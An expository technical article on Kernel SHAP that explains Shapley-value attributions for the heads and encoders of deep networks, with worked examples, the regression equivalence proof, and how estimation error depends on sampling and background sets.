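# Kernel SHAP on parts of deep networks: how many samples it needs and what attributions at a classifier head explain

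## Shapley values and the division of a network into encoder and head

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced Kernel SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. For one input, such as a photograph, it estimates each part's share of the model's output. These shares are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups form and divide what they gain together. Kernel SHAP is a post-hoc attribution method, which means it computes its scores after training and leaves the model unchanged.

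Kernel SHAP uses only a model's outputs, so it works on any model, but it needs a great many outputs, and a deep network takes a lot of computation to produce each one. Most of that computation is usually in the encoder, the long run of layers that turns the input into a list of learned numbers called an embedding. The head, the short final part of the network, turns the embedding into class scores with little computation. Practitioners therefore often run the encoder once and explain the head alone. The attributions then belong to numbers in the embedding instead of pixels or words, and describing what they explain takes some care.

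### The question an attribution answers

Lundberg and Lee tried Kernel SHAP on a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A pixel's score is positive if the pixel raises the output for a class and negative if it lowers it. They used the scores to choose 20% of the pixels to mask in images of an 8, aiming to change the prediction to 3. Over 20 random images, masking shifted the log odds more when the scores were closer to true Shapley values.

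A Shapley attribution measures how much each part of an input contributed to the gap between the model's output and the output it would have given with those parts missing. In the loan example that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) use in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, the attributions show how much each feature influenced the decision on one applicant. They do not show whether the decision was right. They also do not show what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed, because that depends on how income, debt and repayment affect one another in the world. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that confusing attributions with the effects of such changes is a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

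### Players, coalitions and absence

Shapley values use terms from game theory. A player is a unit that receives a score, such as a pixel region, a word, a single number in an embedding, or a group of these. The full set of $n$ players is $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$. A coalition $S$ is any subset of $N$, and its members keep their actual values while the other players count as absent. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the players in $S$ are present.

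The difficulty is in the word "absent". A network with 784 pixel inputs needs 784 numbers, so something has to fill the gaps. The simplest filler is a baseline, a single vector $x'$ that supplies the replacement values:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

Here the players in $S$ take their values from the input $x$ and the rest take theirs from $x'$. Alternatively, the software can use a background set of $B$ examples, taking the absent players' values from each example in turn and averaging the $B$ outputs. The documentation of SHAP, the Python library that implements the method, suggests using the whole training set as background for small problems and a single reference value or a summary by clustering for larger ones. ModelOriented, the group behind an R implementation, describes 50 to 500 rows as typical, or one row of "off" values if the data have a natural one, as MNIST digits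 do. Filling in values from either $x'$ or a background set ignores any dependence between the present and absent players, though there are alternatives that account for it.

Shapley values depend on the baseline. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) used two baselines to explain the same network's prediction of death within fifteen years for the same 74-year-old man. With a baseline drawn from the general population, his age and sex received large scores. With a baseline of older men, the effect of sex vanished, that of age shrank, and physical activity mattered much more.

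### The Shapley value and its four properties

Once $v$ is fixed, the remaining problem is to divide the output among the players. In Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the mathematician who devised the rule describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in value when $i$ joins, $\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The Shapley value averages it. Grouped by coalition size $k$, the formula that Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give becomes:

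$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{k}^{-1} \sum_{\substack{i \notin S \\ |S| = k}} \Delta_i(S)$$

The binomial coefficient counts the coalitions of size $k$ that player $i$ could join. Dividing by it averages within each size, and the factor $1/n$ then averages over the $n$ possible sizes, from 0 to $n-1$, with equal weight. The Shapley value is also the expected change when $i$ joins, if the players join one by one in a random order.

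Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole difference between the full output and the output with every player absent, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two players that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
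- Null player: a player that never changes the value gets zero. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, so are its scores, $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

The uniqueness theorem applies to a given $v$, but a user starts with a model and must choose how to build $v$ from it. Sundararajan and Najmi list several published methods that all compute Shapley values but disagree because each builds $v$ differently. The theorem doesn't establish which method to use, so uniqueness, which people often cite as a reason to trust Shapley-based explanations, is a weaker reason than it sounds.

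### A worked example

Take a head with three inputs,

$$h(z) = z_1 + 2z_2 + z_1 z_3,$$

at the point $z = (1, 1, 1)$, with the baseline $(0, 0, 0)$. Each coalition sets its members to 1 and the others to 0.

| Coalition $S$ | Vector given to $h$ | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 3 |
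| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |

Player 1 adds 1 to the empty coalition. It adds $3 - 2 = 1$ to {2} and $2 - 0 = 2$ to {3}, an average of 1.5 at that size, and $4 - 2 = 2$ to {2, 3}. The three sizes together give

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 + 1.5 + 2) = 1.5.$$

Player 2 adds 2 wherever it joins, so $\phi_2 = 2$. Player 3 adds nothing to the empty coalition, 1 to {1}, nothing to {2}, and 1 to {1, 2}:

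$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(0 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.5.$$

The scores $(1.5, 2, 0.5)$ sum to 4, as efficiency requires.

The four properties give the same scores without the formula. By additivity, the three terms of $h$ can be scored separately. Players 2 and 3 are null in the term $z_1$, so player 1 gets its full value of 1. Player 2 likewise gets the full value of $2z_2$. The product $z_1 z_3$ is worth 1 only when players 1 and 3 are both present, and symmetry splits that value equally between them. The equal split is a convention that the symmetry property imposes, and nothing in $h$ itself determines it. It accounts for half a point of player 1's score and all of player 3's, and it does not affect player 2's.

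Changing the baseline also changes the scores here. With $(1, 0, 0)$ as the baseline, player 1 has the same value whether present or absent, so it becomes a null player. The scores become $(0, 2, 1)$ and sum to $4 - 1 = 3$. With a background set containing both baselines, the scores are the averages $(0.75, 2, 0.75)$. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the Shapley values for a background set are the mean of the Shapley values for each baseline in the set.

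### Encoder, embedding, head and logit

A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them together. The vision transformer DINOv3 ViT-L/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so it divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into $14 \times 14 = 196$ patches. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses it as a frozen encoder, whose weights stay fixed while other parts train, and takes a feature vector of 1,024 numbers from it for each patch.

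Suppose that a developer averages the 196 patch vectors into one vector and trains a single linear layer on it to tell ten kinds of animal apart. Everything up to the average is the encoder $g$. The averaged vector is the embedding $z = g(x)$, and each of its 1,024 numbers is a coordinate. The linear layer is the head $h$. For each class it multiplies every coordinate by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, and the result is that class's logit, a score that a last step converts into a probability. Attribution needs one number to divide, and for classifiers that number is commonly the logit of a chosen class, say "fox". The whole network is then the composition

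$$f(x) = h(g(x)).$$

The Shapley formula needs only players and a value function, so it can be applied at either end of the encoder. At the input, the players can be the 196 patches, with value function $v(S) = f(x_S; x'_{N \setminus S})$. Each coalition is then a partly masked picture that passes through the entire network. At the embedding, the players are the 1,024 coordinates, and the value function is $v(S) = h(z_S; z'_{N \setminus S})$. The encoder has already run, and each coalition is a vector in which some coordinates hold the fox's values and the rest hold replacements. Scores of this second kind are called a head attribution, and the layer at which the network is divided is called the cut point.

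If the baseline embedding is the encoder's output for the baseline image, $z' = g(x')$, the input and head attributions both sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, but their individual scores do not correspond. Suppose a toy encoder turns two pixels into three coordinates, $g(x_1, x_2) = (x_1,\ x_1 x_2,\ x_2)$, and feeds them to the head from the worked example. The whole network is then $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_1x_2$. At $x = (1, 1)$ with a baseline of zeros, the embedding is $(1, 1, 1)$ and the head attribution is $(1.5, 2, 0.5)$ as before. The input attribution is $(2.5, 1.5)$. Both sum to 4, but the middle coordinate's score of 2 can't be assigned to either pixel because both pixels jointly produced that coordinate. Moving the cut point changes the players from pixels to embedding coordinates. It also changes the model being explained, since the head attribution evaluates $g$ only on the original image and the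 baseline.

Explaining a network from a later cut point is common. SHAP's tutorial *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* uses a gradient-based method to explain an image classifier at its seventh layer. The stated reason is that higher layers are easier to explain because they are closer to the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to small classifiers whose input is a vector of 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-encodes a language model's activations so that few entries are non-zero. The linear classifier has about 1,400 non-zero weights, so the other 31,000 or so coordinates are null players under any baseline, even if they matter elsewhere in the language model.

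Shapley values can also explain the encoder alone. *CLAIRE* (2026), a system for monitoring factory sensors, detaches its encoder and scores each sensor's contribution to one embedding coordinate at a time. These scores explain how the input produced a coordinate, but not how that coordinate affects the head's output.

### Why exact values need $2^n$ evaluations

Each player is either in a coalition or out of it, so $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions. The formula gives every coalition a non-zero weight in every player's score. If nothing is known about the model in advance, no coalition can be skipped, because two value functions that differ on only one coalition could have different Shapley values.

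With three players, the exact calculation needed eight evaluations. ModelOriented's *Kernel SHAP* computes exact values by default only up to eight features, or 256 coalitions. Sarpong and Commey put the general limit near 20 features, or 1,048,576 coalitions. The 196 patches of the fox image form about $10^{59}$ coalitions and the 1,024 coordinates of its embedding about $10^{308}$, so evaluating every coalition is infeasible at either cut point. Explaining the head makes each evaluation fast, but in this classifier it also raises the number of players fivefold.

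In a linear head, a coordinate makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition, as player 2 did above, so its score is its weight times its difference from the baseline, $\phi_i = w_i(z_i - z'_i)$. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) uses this formula to compute exact scores for the embedding coordinates of SensorFM, an encoder for data from wearable devices. A head with a hidden layer generally has no such formula.

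Other attribution methods avoid the count in different ways. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and, for each player, adds up the model's slope in that player's direction along the line. Deep SHAP passes backwards through a network and combines the Shapley values of its small components into approximate values for the whole. LIME evaluates the model on perturbed copies of the input and fits a simple model, usually linear, giving more weight to copies close to the original. LIME's weights are chosen by judgement, while Kernel SHAP keeps the linear fit but uses the weights that make the fitted coefficients Shapley values.

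## How Kernel SHAP recovers Shapley values by regression

Kernel SHAP treats each coalition as a data point in a linear regression. The predictors are $n$ ones and zeros that mark which players are present, the response is $v(S)$, and the fitted formula is

$$v(S) \approx v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i.$$

The coefficient $\phi_i$ is a fixed amount that player $i$ adds whenever it is present. In a real network, that amount depends on which other players are present, so no set of coefficients matches the value of every coalition. The best fit depends on how much weight each coalition gets, and under one particular weighting the best-fitting coefficients are the Shapley values.

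Charnes and colleagues published this result in 1988, in work on cooperative games. Lundberg and Lee reached it by asking which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and noticed the parallel with the older work while preparing their paper.

### The algorithm step by step

Take the fox classifier again, with the 196 patches as players and a background set of $B$ images.

1. Draw $m$ masks. A mask is a list of $n$ ones and zeros, with a 1 for each present player. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes the usual way to draw one: pick a size $s$ from 1 to $n-1$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$, then pick a coalition of that size uniformly at random.
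2. Build the masked inputs. Patches marked 1 keep the fox's pixels, and patches marked 0 take the pixels of a background image. Each mask produces $B$ pictures, one per background image.
3. Run the network on the $B$ pictures and average the fox logits. The average is $v(S)$. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the present features, and this average approximates it if the features are independent.
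4. Give each coalition of size $s$ the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}.$$

5. Find the scores that minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{S} w(|S|)\Big(v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - v(S)\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

Lundberg and Lee's formula for the weight also has a factor of $n-1$ in the numerator, which scales every weight equally and leaves the solution unchanged.

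The weight should enter only once. If the software draws masks with probability proportional to $w$, as in step 1, heavy coalitions already turn up more often, and the regression should count every draw equally. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set the method out in this form and give its solution. Let $\hat A$ be the $n \times n$ matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ is the share of drawn masks in which players $i$ and $j$ are both present. Let $\hat b_i$ be the average over all draws of $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$, counted as zero when $i$ is absent. With $V = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ and $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones, the scores are

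$$\hat\phi = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b - V}{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right).$$

The first part, $\hat A^{-1}\hat b$, is the ordinary least squares solution. The second part corrects it so that the scores sum to $V$. This step does not run the network. For the fox image, it requires solving a system of 196 equations.

### Why very small and very large coalitions weigh most

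When only one patch is present, the output reflects what that patch does alone, and when only one is absent, it reflects what the picture loses without that patch. When half the patches are present, the output mixes the effects of 98 patches, so it is hard to tell what any one of them did.

A coalition of one patch has weight $1/(196 \cdot 195)$, or about $3 \times 10^{-5}$, while each coalition of 98 patches has weight of about $2 \times 10^{-62}$. Most of the gap is due to the binomial coefficient. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, and there are 196 coalitions of one patch but about $6 \times 10^{57}$ of 98, so each coalition of 98 gets a much smaller share.

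Adding up the weights of all coalitions of one size cancels the binomial coefficient and leaves a total weight of $1/(s(n-s))$. This total is still 49 times larger at size 1 than at size 98. Among masks drawn in proportion to the weights, about 17% have exactly one patch present or one absent, and about 0.2% have 98 present.

This remaining factor makes the regression treat coalition sizes equally, as the Shapley formula does. A coalition of size $s$ has $s$ members and $n-s$ non-members, and before weighting, its influence on the fitted scores grows with the product $s(n-s)$, which the factor cancels. Musco and Witter calculate that a coalition's influence after weighting is $w(s)\,s(n-s) = \binom{n}{s}^{-1}$, which sums to 1 over all coalitions of a given size.

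The weight formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions. Lundberg and Lee treat these weights as infinite, which forces the fitted formula to match the model exactly at those two points. The intercept is therefore fixed at $v(\emptyset)$, and the scores must sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

### The three-coordinate example

The head $h(z) = z_1 + 2z_2 + z_1z_3$ had Shapley values of $(1.5, 2, 0.5)$ at the point $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros. With $n = 3$, the weight is $1/(3 \cdot 1 \cdot 2) = 1/6$ at size 1 and $1/(3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1) = 1/6$ at size 2. All six coalitions between the empty and the full one weigh the same, so the regression minimises the plain sum

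$$(\phi_1 - 1)^2 + (\phi_2 - 2)^2 + \phi_3^2 + (\phi_1 + \phi_2 - 3)^2 + (\phi_1 + \phi_3 - 2)^2 + (\phi_2 + \phi_3 - 2)^2$$

subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3 = 4$.

The constraint turns each pair into a single unknown. Since $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 4 - \phi_3$, the fourth term equals $(1 - \phi_3)^2$. In the same way the fifth equals $(2 - \phi_2)^2$ and the sixth $(2 - \phi_1)^2$. Collecting terms by player gives

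$$\big[(\phi_1 - 1)^2 + (\phi_1 - 2)^2\big] + 2(\phi_2 - 2)^2 + \big[\phi_3^2 + (\phi_3 - 1)^2\big].$$

Each bracket is smallest at the midpoint of its two targets, so $\phi_1 = 1.5$, $\phi_2 = 2$ and $\phi_3 = 0.5$. These sum to 4, so the constraint holds and they are the solution. (If all three coordinates interacted, the midpoints would generally miss the required total, and the constraint would shift all three by the same amount.)

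The fitted formula is still wrong for some coalitions. It predicts 1.5 for {1}, where the head gives 1, and 3.5 for {1, 2}, where the head gives 3. It is also off by 0.5 on {3} and {2, 3}. These errors come from the product $z_1z_3$, which no sum of separate contributions can reproduce. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes the Shapley values as a projection of $v$ onto the additive functions that satisfy efficiency. They give the closest such function to the head, and the remaining errors measure how much that function leaves out.

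### Why the equivalence holds in general

Musco and Witter's proof begins by expanding the squares in the objective. The coefficient of $\phi_i^2$ is the total weight of the coalitions that contain $i$, and the coefficient of each product $\phi_i\phi_j$ comes from the total weight of those that contain both $i$ and $j$. By symmetry this second total is the same for every pair, so call it $c$. The first total exceeds it by the weight of the coalitions that contain $i$ but not $j$. There are $\binom{n-2}{s-1}$ of those at size $s$, and the difference is

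$$\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{s-1}w(s) = \sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{n(n-1)} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

The terms are equal because $w(s)$ is the same as $1/\binom{n-2}{s-1}$ up to a constant, a form that *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) uses for the kernel. The quadratic part of the objective is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi_i^2 + c\Big(\sum_i \phi_i\Big)^2,$$

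and the constraint fixes the second term at $cV^2$. No products of different players' scores remain to be minimised, just as none remained in the example.

Now let $b_i$ be the weighted sum of $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$ over the coalitions that contain $i$. Minimising with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint gives

$$\phi_i = n b_i + k, \qquad k = \frac{V}{n} - \sum_j b_j.$$

To confirm that these are the Shapley values, it is enough to look at one coalition at a time, because both the regression solution and the Shapley formula are linear in $v$. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) builds its own proof on this observation. Suppose that $v(S)$ rises by 1 for one coalition of size $s$. Then $b_i$ rises by $w(s)$ for each of its $s$ members, and $k$ falls by $s\,w(s)$. A member's score rises by $(n-s)w(s)$ and a non-member's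 falls by $s\,w(s)$, where

$$(n-s)\,w(s) = \frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{s-1}^{-1}, \qquad s\,w(s) = \frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}.$$

These are the factors in the Shapley formula. The first applies to a member of $S$, treated as the last to join, and the second to a non-member, treated as the next to join. As in the formula, the full and empty coalitions affect each score only through $V/n$.

### What happens when some coalitions are missing

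The cancellation in the proof requires every pair of players to occur together with the same total weight. A sample of coalitions does not have that balance, so regression on it only estimates the Shapley values. In the three-coordinate example, suppose the software evaluates only {1}, {2}, and the full and empty coalitions. The fit gives $\phi_1 = 1$ and $\phi_2 = 2$, and the constraint then gives $\phi_3 = 1$, twice its true value. Since the constraint forces the correct sum, here 4, on any sample, a correct sum is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

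With {2, 3} and {1, 3} instead, the fit gives $(2, 2, 0)$. With all four coalitions, it gives the exact Shapley values, $(1.5, 2, 0.5)$. This exactness depends on the head as well as the sample. The four coalitions form two complementary pairs, and Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that paired sampling gives exact values if no more than two players interact at a time.

Mayer and Wüthrich show that Kernel SHAP's scores for a purely additive model are exact once the sampled masks determine a unique solution, which takes at least $n-1$ masks. For a linear head on 1,024 coordinates, 1,023 suitable masks are enough, although the formula $w_i(z_i - z'_i)$ gives the same scores without sampling. With fewer than $n-1$ masks, many sets of scores fit equally well, and Kernel SHAP must use another rule to choose among them.

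For a model whose interactions are unknown, only the complete set of coalitions guarantees exact values. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that even then, the regression must not penalize the size or number of the scores. Lundberg and Lee's theorem has the same condition, but their experiments on sample efficiency used a version of the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. The penalty can reduce sampling error when few features matter, but it breaks the exact equivalence with Shapley values.

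Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for their MNIST digits, whose 784 pixels have about $10^{236}$ possible coalitions. Covert and Lee show that the estimates converge to the Shapley values as the number of samples grows, but convergence alone does not show how large the error is at 50,000.

### LIME fits the same formula with other weights

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. Later in the same year, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) described their examples as approximations of Shapley values under a different weighting kernel. LIME's weight for a masked input at distance $D$ from the original is

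$$\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2),$$

where the user chooses the width $\sigma$. This weight falls steadily as more players go missing, while the Shapley kernel rises again for nearly empty coalitions. LIME also has no constraint on the sum of the scores. To keep explanations short, it first selects a limited number of features, ten image regions in one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, and fits coefficients to those alone.

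The weights affect the scores for the three-coordinate head. Suppose $D$ is the Euclidean distance between masks, so that $D^2$ is the number of absent players, and $\sigma = 1$. A fit to all eight coalitions, with a free intercept and no limit on the number of features, gives scores of about $(1.73, 2, 0.73)$. They sum to 4.46, although the output changes by only 4. Players 1 and 3 each get 0.73 of the value of the product $z_1z_3$ instead of half, because the weights favor coalitions near the full input, where the other player is usually present.

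Lundberg and Lee tested which scores people find natural. In one of their stories, a patient's sickness score is 0 with neither fever nor cough, 5 with only one of them, and 2 with both. For a patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is 1, whereas the LIME weights above would give each about $-0.85$. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much more with the Shapley values than with the other methods, though they asked only 30 people about this story and 52 about a second one, on how three men should share a prize.

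LIME is meant to describe the model's behaviour close to the input, and its negative scores do this correctly, since removing either symptom from this patient raises the sickness score from 2 to 5. The Shapley values instead divide up the total change in score from a patient with no symptoms. LIME's weighting may be better for a user who wants to know about small changes to the input, but a user who needs scores that add up to the output difference needs the Shapley kernel. LIME also has no principle for choosing $\sigma$, and the choice changes the scores.

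### Permutation sampling and the reuse of evaluations

A more direct way to estimate Shapley values is to sample marginal contributions. Permutation sampling starts from the empty coalition and adds the players one at a time in random order. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes this as a walk that needs $n+1$ evaluations and produces one marginal contribution for every player. Averaging each player's contributions over many walks gives the estimates.

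For the order 1, 3, 2 in the example, the walk goes through the values 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the contributions are 1 for player 1, 1 for player 3 and 2 for player 2. The value $v(\{1,3\}) = 2$ is used in two of them, since it ends player 3's step and begins player 2's. Each evaluation in a walk is used for at most two players, however many there are. On the fox image, one walk takes 197 evaluations and yields one contribution per patch.

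In the regression, each evaluation affects every score. By the formulas in the proof, if the fit includes all coalitions and $v(\{1,3\})$ rises by 0.6, the scores of players 1 and 3 each rise by 0.1 and player 2's score falls by 0.2. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) credits the method's sampling efficiency to using every evaluation for all the scores. The evaluations don't depend on one another, so the software can run them in any order or all at once before the final fit.

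Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, argue for comparing estimators by how many times they evaluate $v$, since access to the model is the bottleneck in machine learning. Counting marginal contributions hides the difference between methods that reuse evaluations and those that do not.

Using every evaluation for every player is not enough to make the estimates accurate. One could also do this by averaging $v(S)$ over coalitions with a player and subtracting a separate average over coalitions without it, but Musco and Witter report that this tends to do poorly because the two averages vary so much. Each $v(S)$ contains the effects of all the players in $S$, and subtracting the averages leaves much of that variation in. The regression estimates all the players' effects together and can account for most of that variation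 when the model is close to additive.

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with a sampler that estimates each feature separately. They explained one prediction from a decision tree that uses all 10 of its features and one from a tree that uses 3 of 100, repeating the estimates 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer model evaluations, especially with the lasso penalty. This supports reusing evaluations across features, but the comparison covers only two small trees. A sampler that shares its walks among all the features would also have been a stronger baseline.

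### What model-agnostic means for a network

Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation method model-agnostic if it treats the model as a black box. Kernel SHAP qualifies because it uses the model only at step 3, as a function that takes an input and returns a number. Two networks that return the same outputs for the same masked inputs get the same scores, even if their internal structures differ.

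The function can therefore be any part of a network that software can call separately. To explain the head of the fox classifier, a developer passes in $h$, the fox's embedding $z$, and a background set of embeddings that the encoder computed in advance. To explain the last few layers, the developer passes in those layers and the values that enter them. The masks, the weights and the regression are the same in both cases.

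The inputs to the part must determine its output. They do not if a skip connection, which carries values from an early layer directly to a later one, bypasses the cut point. The developer must then either include the bypassing values among the players or hold them fixed, and the two choices define different value functions.

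## How estimation error depends on the number of coalitions

Two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same fox image usually give different scores, because each run draws different coalitions. The differences shrink as the number of coalitions $m$ grows. Another error comes from the values $v(S)$, which the software estimates by averaging the model's output over a background set. If every coalition uses the same background set, more coalitions do not reduce this error.

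### Coalition error and background error

Suppose the replacement values for the three-coordinate head $h(z) = z_1 + 2z_2 + z_1z_3$ should come from a population in which half the embeddings are $(0,0,0)$ and half are $(1,0,0)$. The Shapley values for that population are $(0.75, 2, 0.75)$, the average of $(1.5, 2, 0.5)$ for the first embedding and $(0, 2, 1)$ for the second. If the background set is a single embedding drawn at random, evaluating all eight coalitions gives the exact Shapley values for that embedding, but player 1's score is off by 0.75 from its population value. With $B$ random embeddings, the scores are an average over $B$ baselines, and the standard deviation of player 1's error is $0.75/\sqrt{B}$, or 0.075 for $B = 100$.

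When one random background set serves every coalition, the expected squared error is roughly

$$\frac{a}{m} + \frac{c}{B},$$

where $a$ depends on how strongly the players interact and $c$ on how much the scores vary between baselines. The run takes about $T = mB$ model evaluations. For a fixed $T$, the sum is smallest at $B = \sqrt{cT/a}$, so a user who can afford four times as many evaluations should double both $m$ and $B$.

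The software could instead draw a new background example independently for each sampled coalition. Covert and Lee do this for what they call stochastic cooperative games, in which a coalition's value is random. The noise in the values averages out as $m$ grows. Only the values of the empty and full coalitions need an accurate average in advance, because the whole fit depends on them. Covert and Lee used this design for two methods that explain a model over an entire dataset, where estimators that averaged over the data for every coalition were too slow to run to convergence.

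Musco and Witter added normally distributed noise to each $v(S)$ at a budget of $m = 10n$. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 or more, it dominated the error, and the choice between the better estimators made little difference. On a dataset with only four features, the budget covered every coalition, so the noise was the only source of error. Their noise is independent across coalitions, as it would be if each coalition used fresh background draws. With a fixed background set, the errors are not independent, because the same few examples affect every value.

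There is no background error if the user has chosen a particular baseline because that is the comparison they want. Research on the accuracy of Kernel SHAP mostly treats $v$ as given too, so its error figures do not include background error.

### Bias and variance

Covert and Lee separated the squared error from coalition sampling into bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the average of many runs and the true Shapley values, and variance is the spread of the runs around their average. Kernel SHAP's bias is hard to calculate because its solution, $\hat A^{-1}\hat b$ with a correction for the sum, combines two quantities that depend on the same random masks.

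For comparison, they built a version that replaces the sampled matrix $\hat A$ with its expected value $A$. $A$ depends only on the sampling rule, so the software can calculate it without running the model. Its diagonal entries, for example, are all $1/2$, because each player is present in half of the masks on average. This estimator is provably unbiased, and its variance falls in proportion to $1/m$.

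They then explained one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times with the original Kernel SHAP and 250 times with the unbiased version. Nearly all the error was variance in both cases, and the original had much lower variance. In a larger test with 100 predictions from each of four datasets, the unbiased version needed 24 to 36 times as many samples as the original on three datasets and about 1,270 times as many on the fourth.

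*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives the leading term of the error for many Shapley estimators, which explains why an estimated matrix works better than the exact one. The error of the unbiased version depends on the whole of $v(S)$, while the error of the regression depends only on the part of $v(S)$ that the best additive formula misses. If player 2 happens to appear in too many masks, both $\hat b$ and $\hat A$ reflect the excess, so the regression corrects for it, which is not possible with the exact matrix $A$.

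For the three-coordinate head with masks drawn independently, the expected squared error, summed over the three scores, is about $1/m$ for the original version and $20.8/m$ for the unbiased version. At $m = 100$, the typical total error, which is the square root of this, is about 0.1 for the original and 0.46 for the unbiased version.

Covert and Lee could not prove that the variance of the original Kernel SHAP falls as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of sampled coalitions, but they found that the variance multiplied by $m$ stayed constant as $m$ grew. At this rate, halving the typical error takes four times as many coalitions.

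### Leverage scores and a different sampling rule

Kernel SHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to their regression weights $w(s)$. Musco and Witter call this choice heuristic. The weights determine which scores the complete regression returns, but they are not necessarily the best probabilities for choosing a sample. For that purpose, statisticians often use leverage scores. The leverage score of a row $x$ in a regression with data matrix $X$ is

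$$\ell = x\,(X^\top X)^{+}\,x^\top,$$

where the plus sign denotes a pseudo-inverse, which works even if the matrix has no ordinary inverse. If the response at that row rises by 1, the fitted value there rises by $\ell$. A row that alone carries information about some coefficient has a leverage score of 1, and a row that resembles many others has a score near 0.

The full Shapley regression has $2^n - 2$ rows, too many to process one by one, but its symmetry gives the scores a simple form. Because the constraint fixes the sum of the Shapley values, the regression only has to find how they differ from one another. Subtracting the average entry, $s/n$, from a mask of size $s$ leaves $s$ entries of $1 - s/n$ and $n - s$ entries of $-s/n$. The squared length of this centred mask is

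$$s\left(1-\frac{s}{n}\right)^2 + (n-s)\left(\frac{s}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{s(n-s)}{n}.$$

The quadratic part of the objective, derived earlier, is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi_i^2$ plus a constant. For vectors that sum to zero, $X^\top X$ therefore multiplies by $1/n$ and its pseudo-inverse multiplies by $n$. Including the regression weight gives

$$\ell = w(s)\cdot n\cdot\frac{s(n-s)}{n} = w(s)\,s(n-s) = \binom{n}{s}^{-1}.$$

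For the three-coordinate head, each of the six coalitions has a leverage score of $1/3$. These scores sum to 2, the number of attributions still free once the constraint fixes their total.

The leverage scores of all coalitions of a given size sum to 1, so sampling in proportion to leverage means picking a size from 1 to $n-1$ uniformly at random and then a coalition of that size uniformly at random. Musco and Witter call this method Leverage SHAP. To keep the Shapley values as the regression's target, it weights each sampled coalition by $w(s)$ divided by the coalition's sampling probability. This ratio is proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$.

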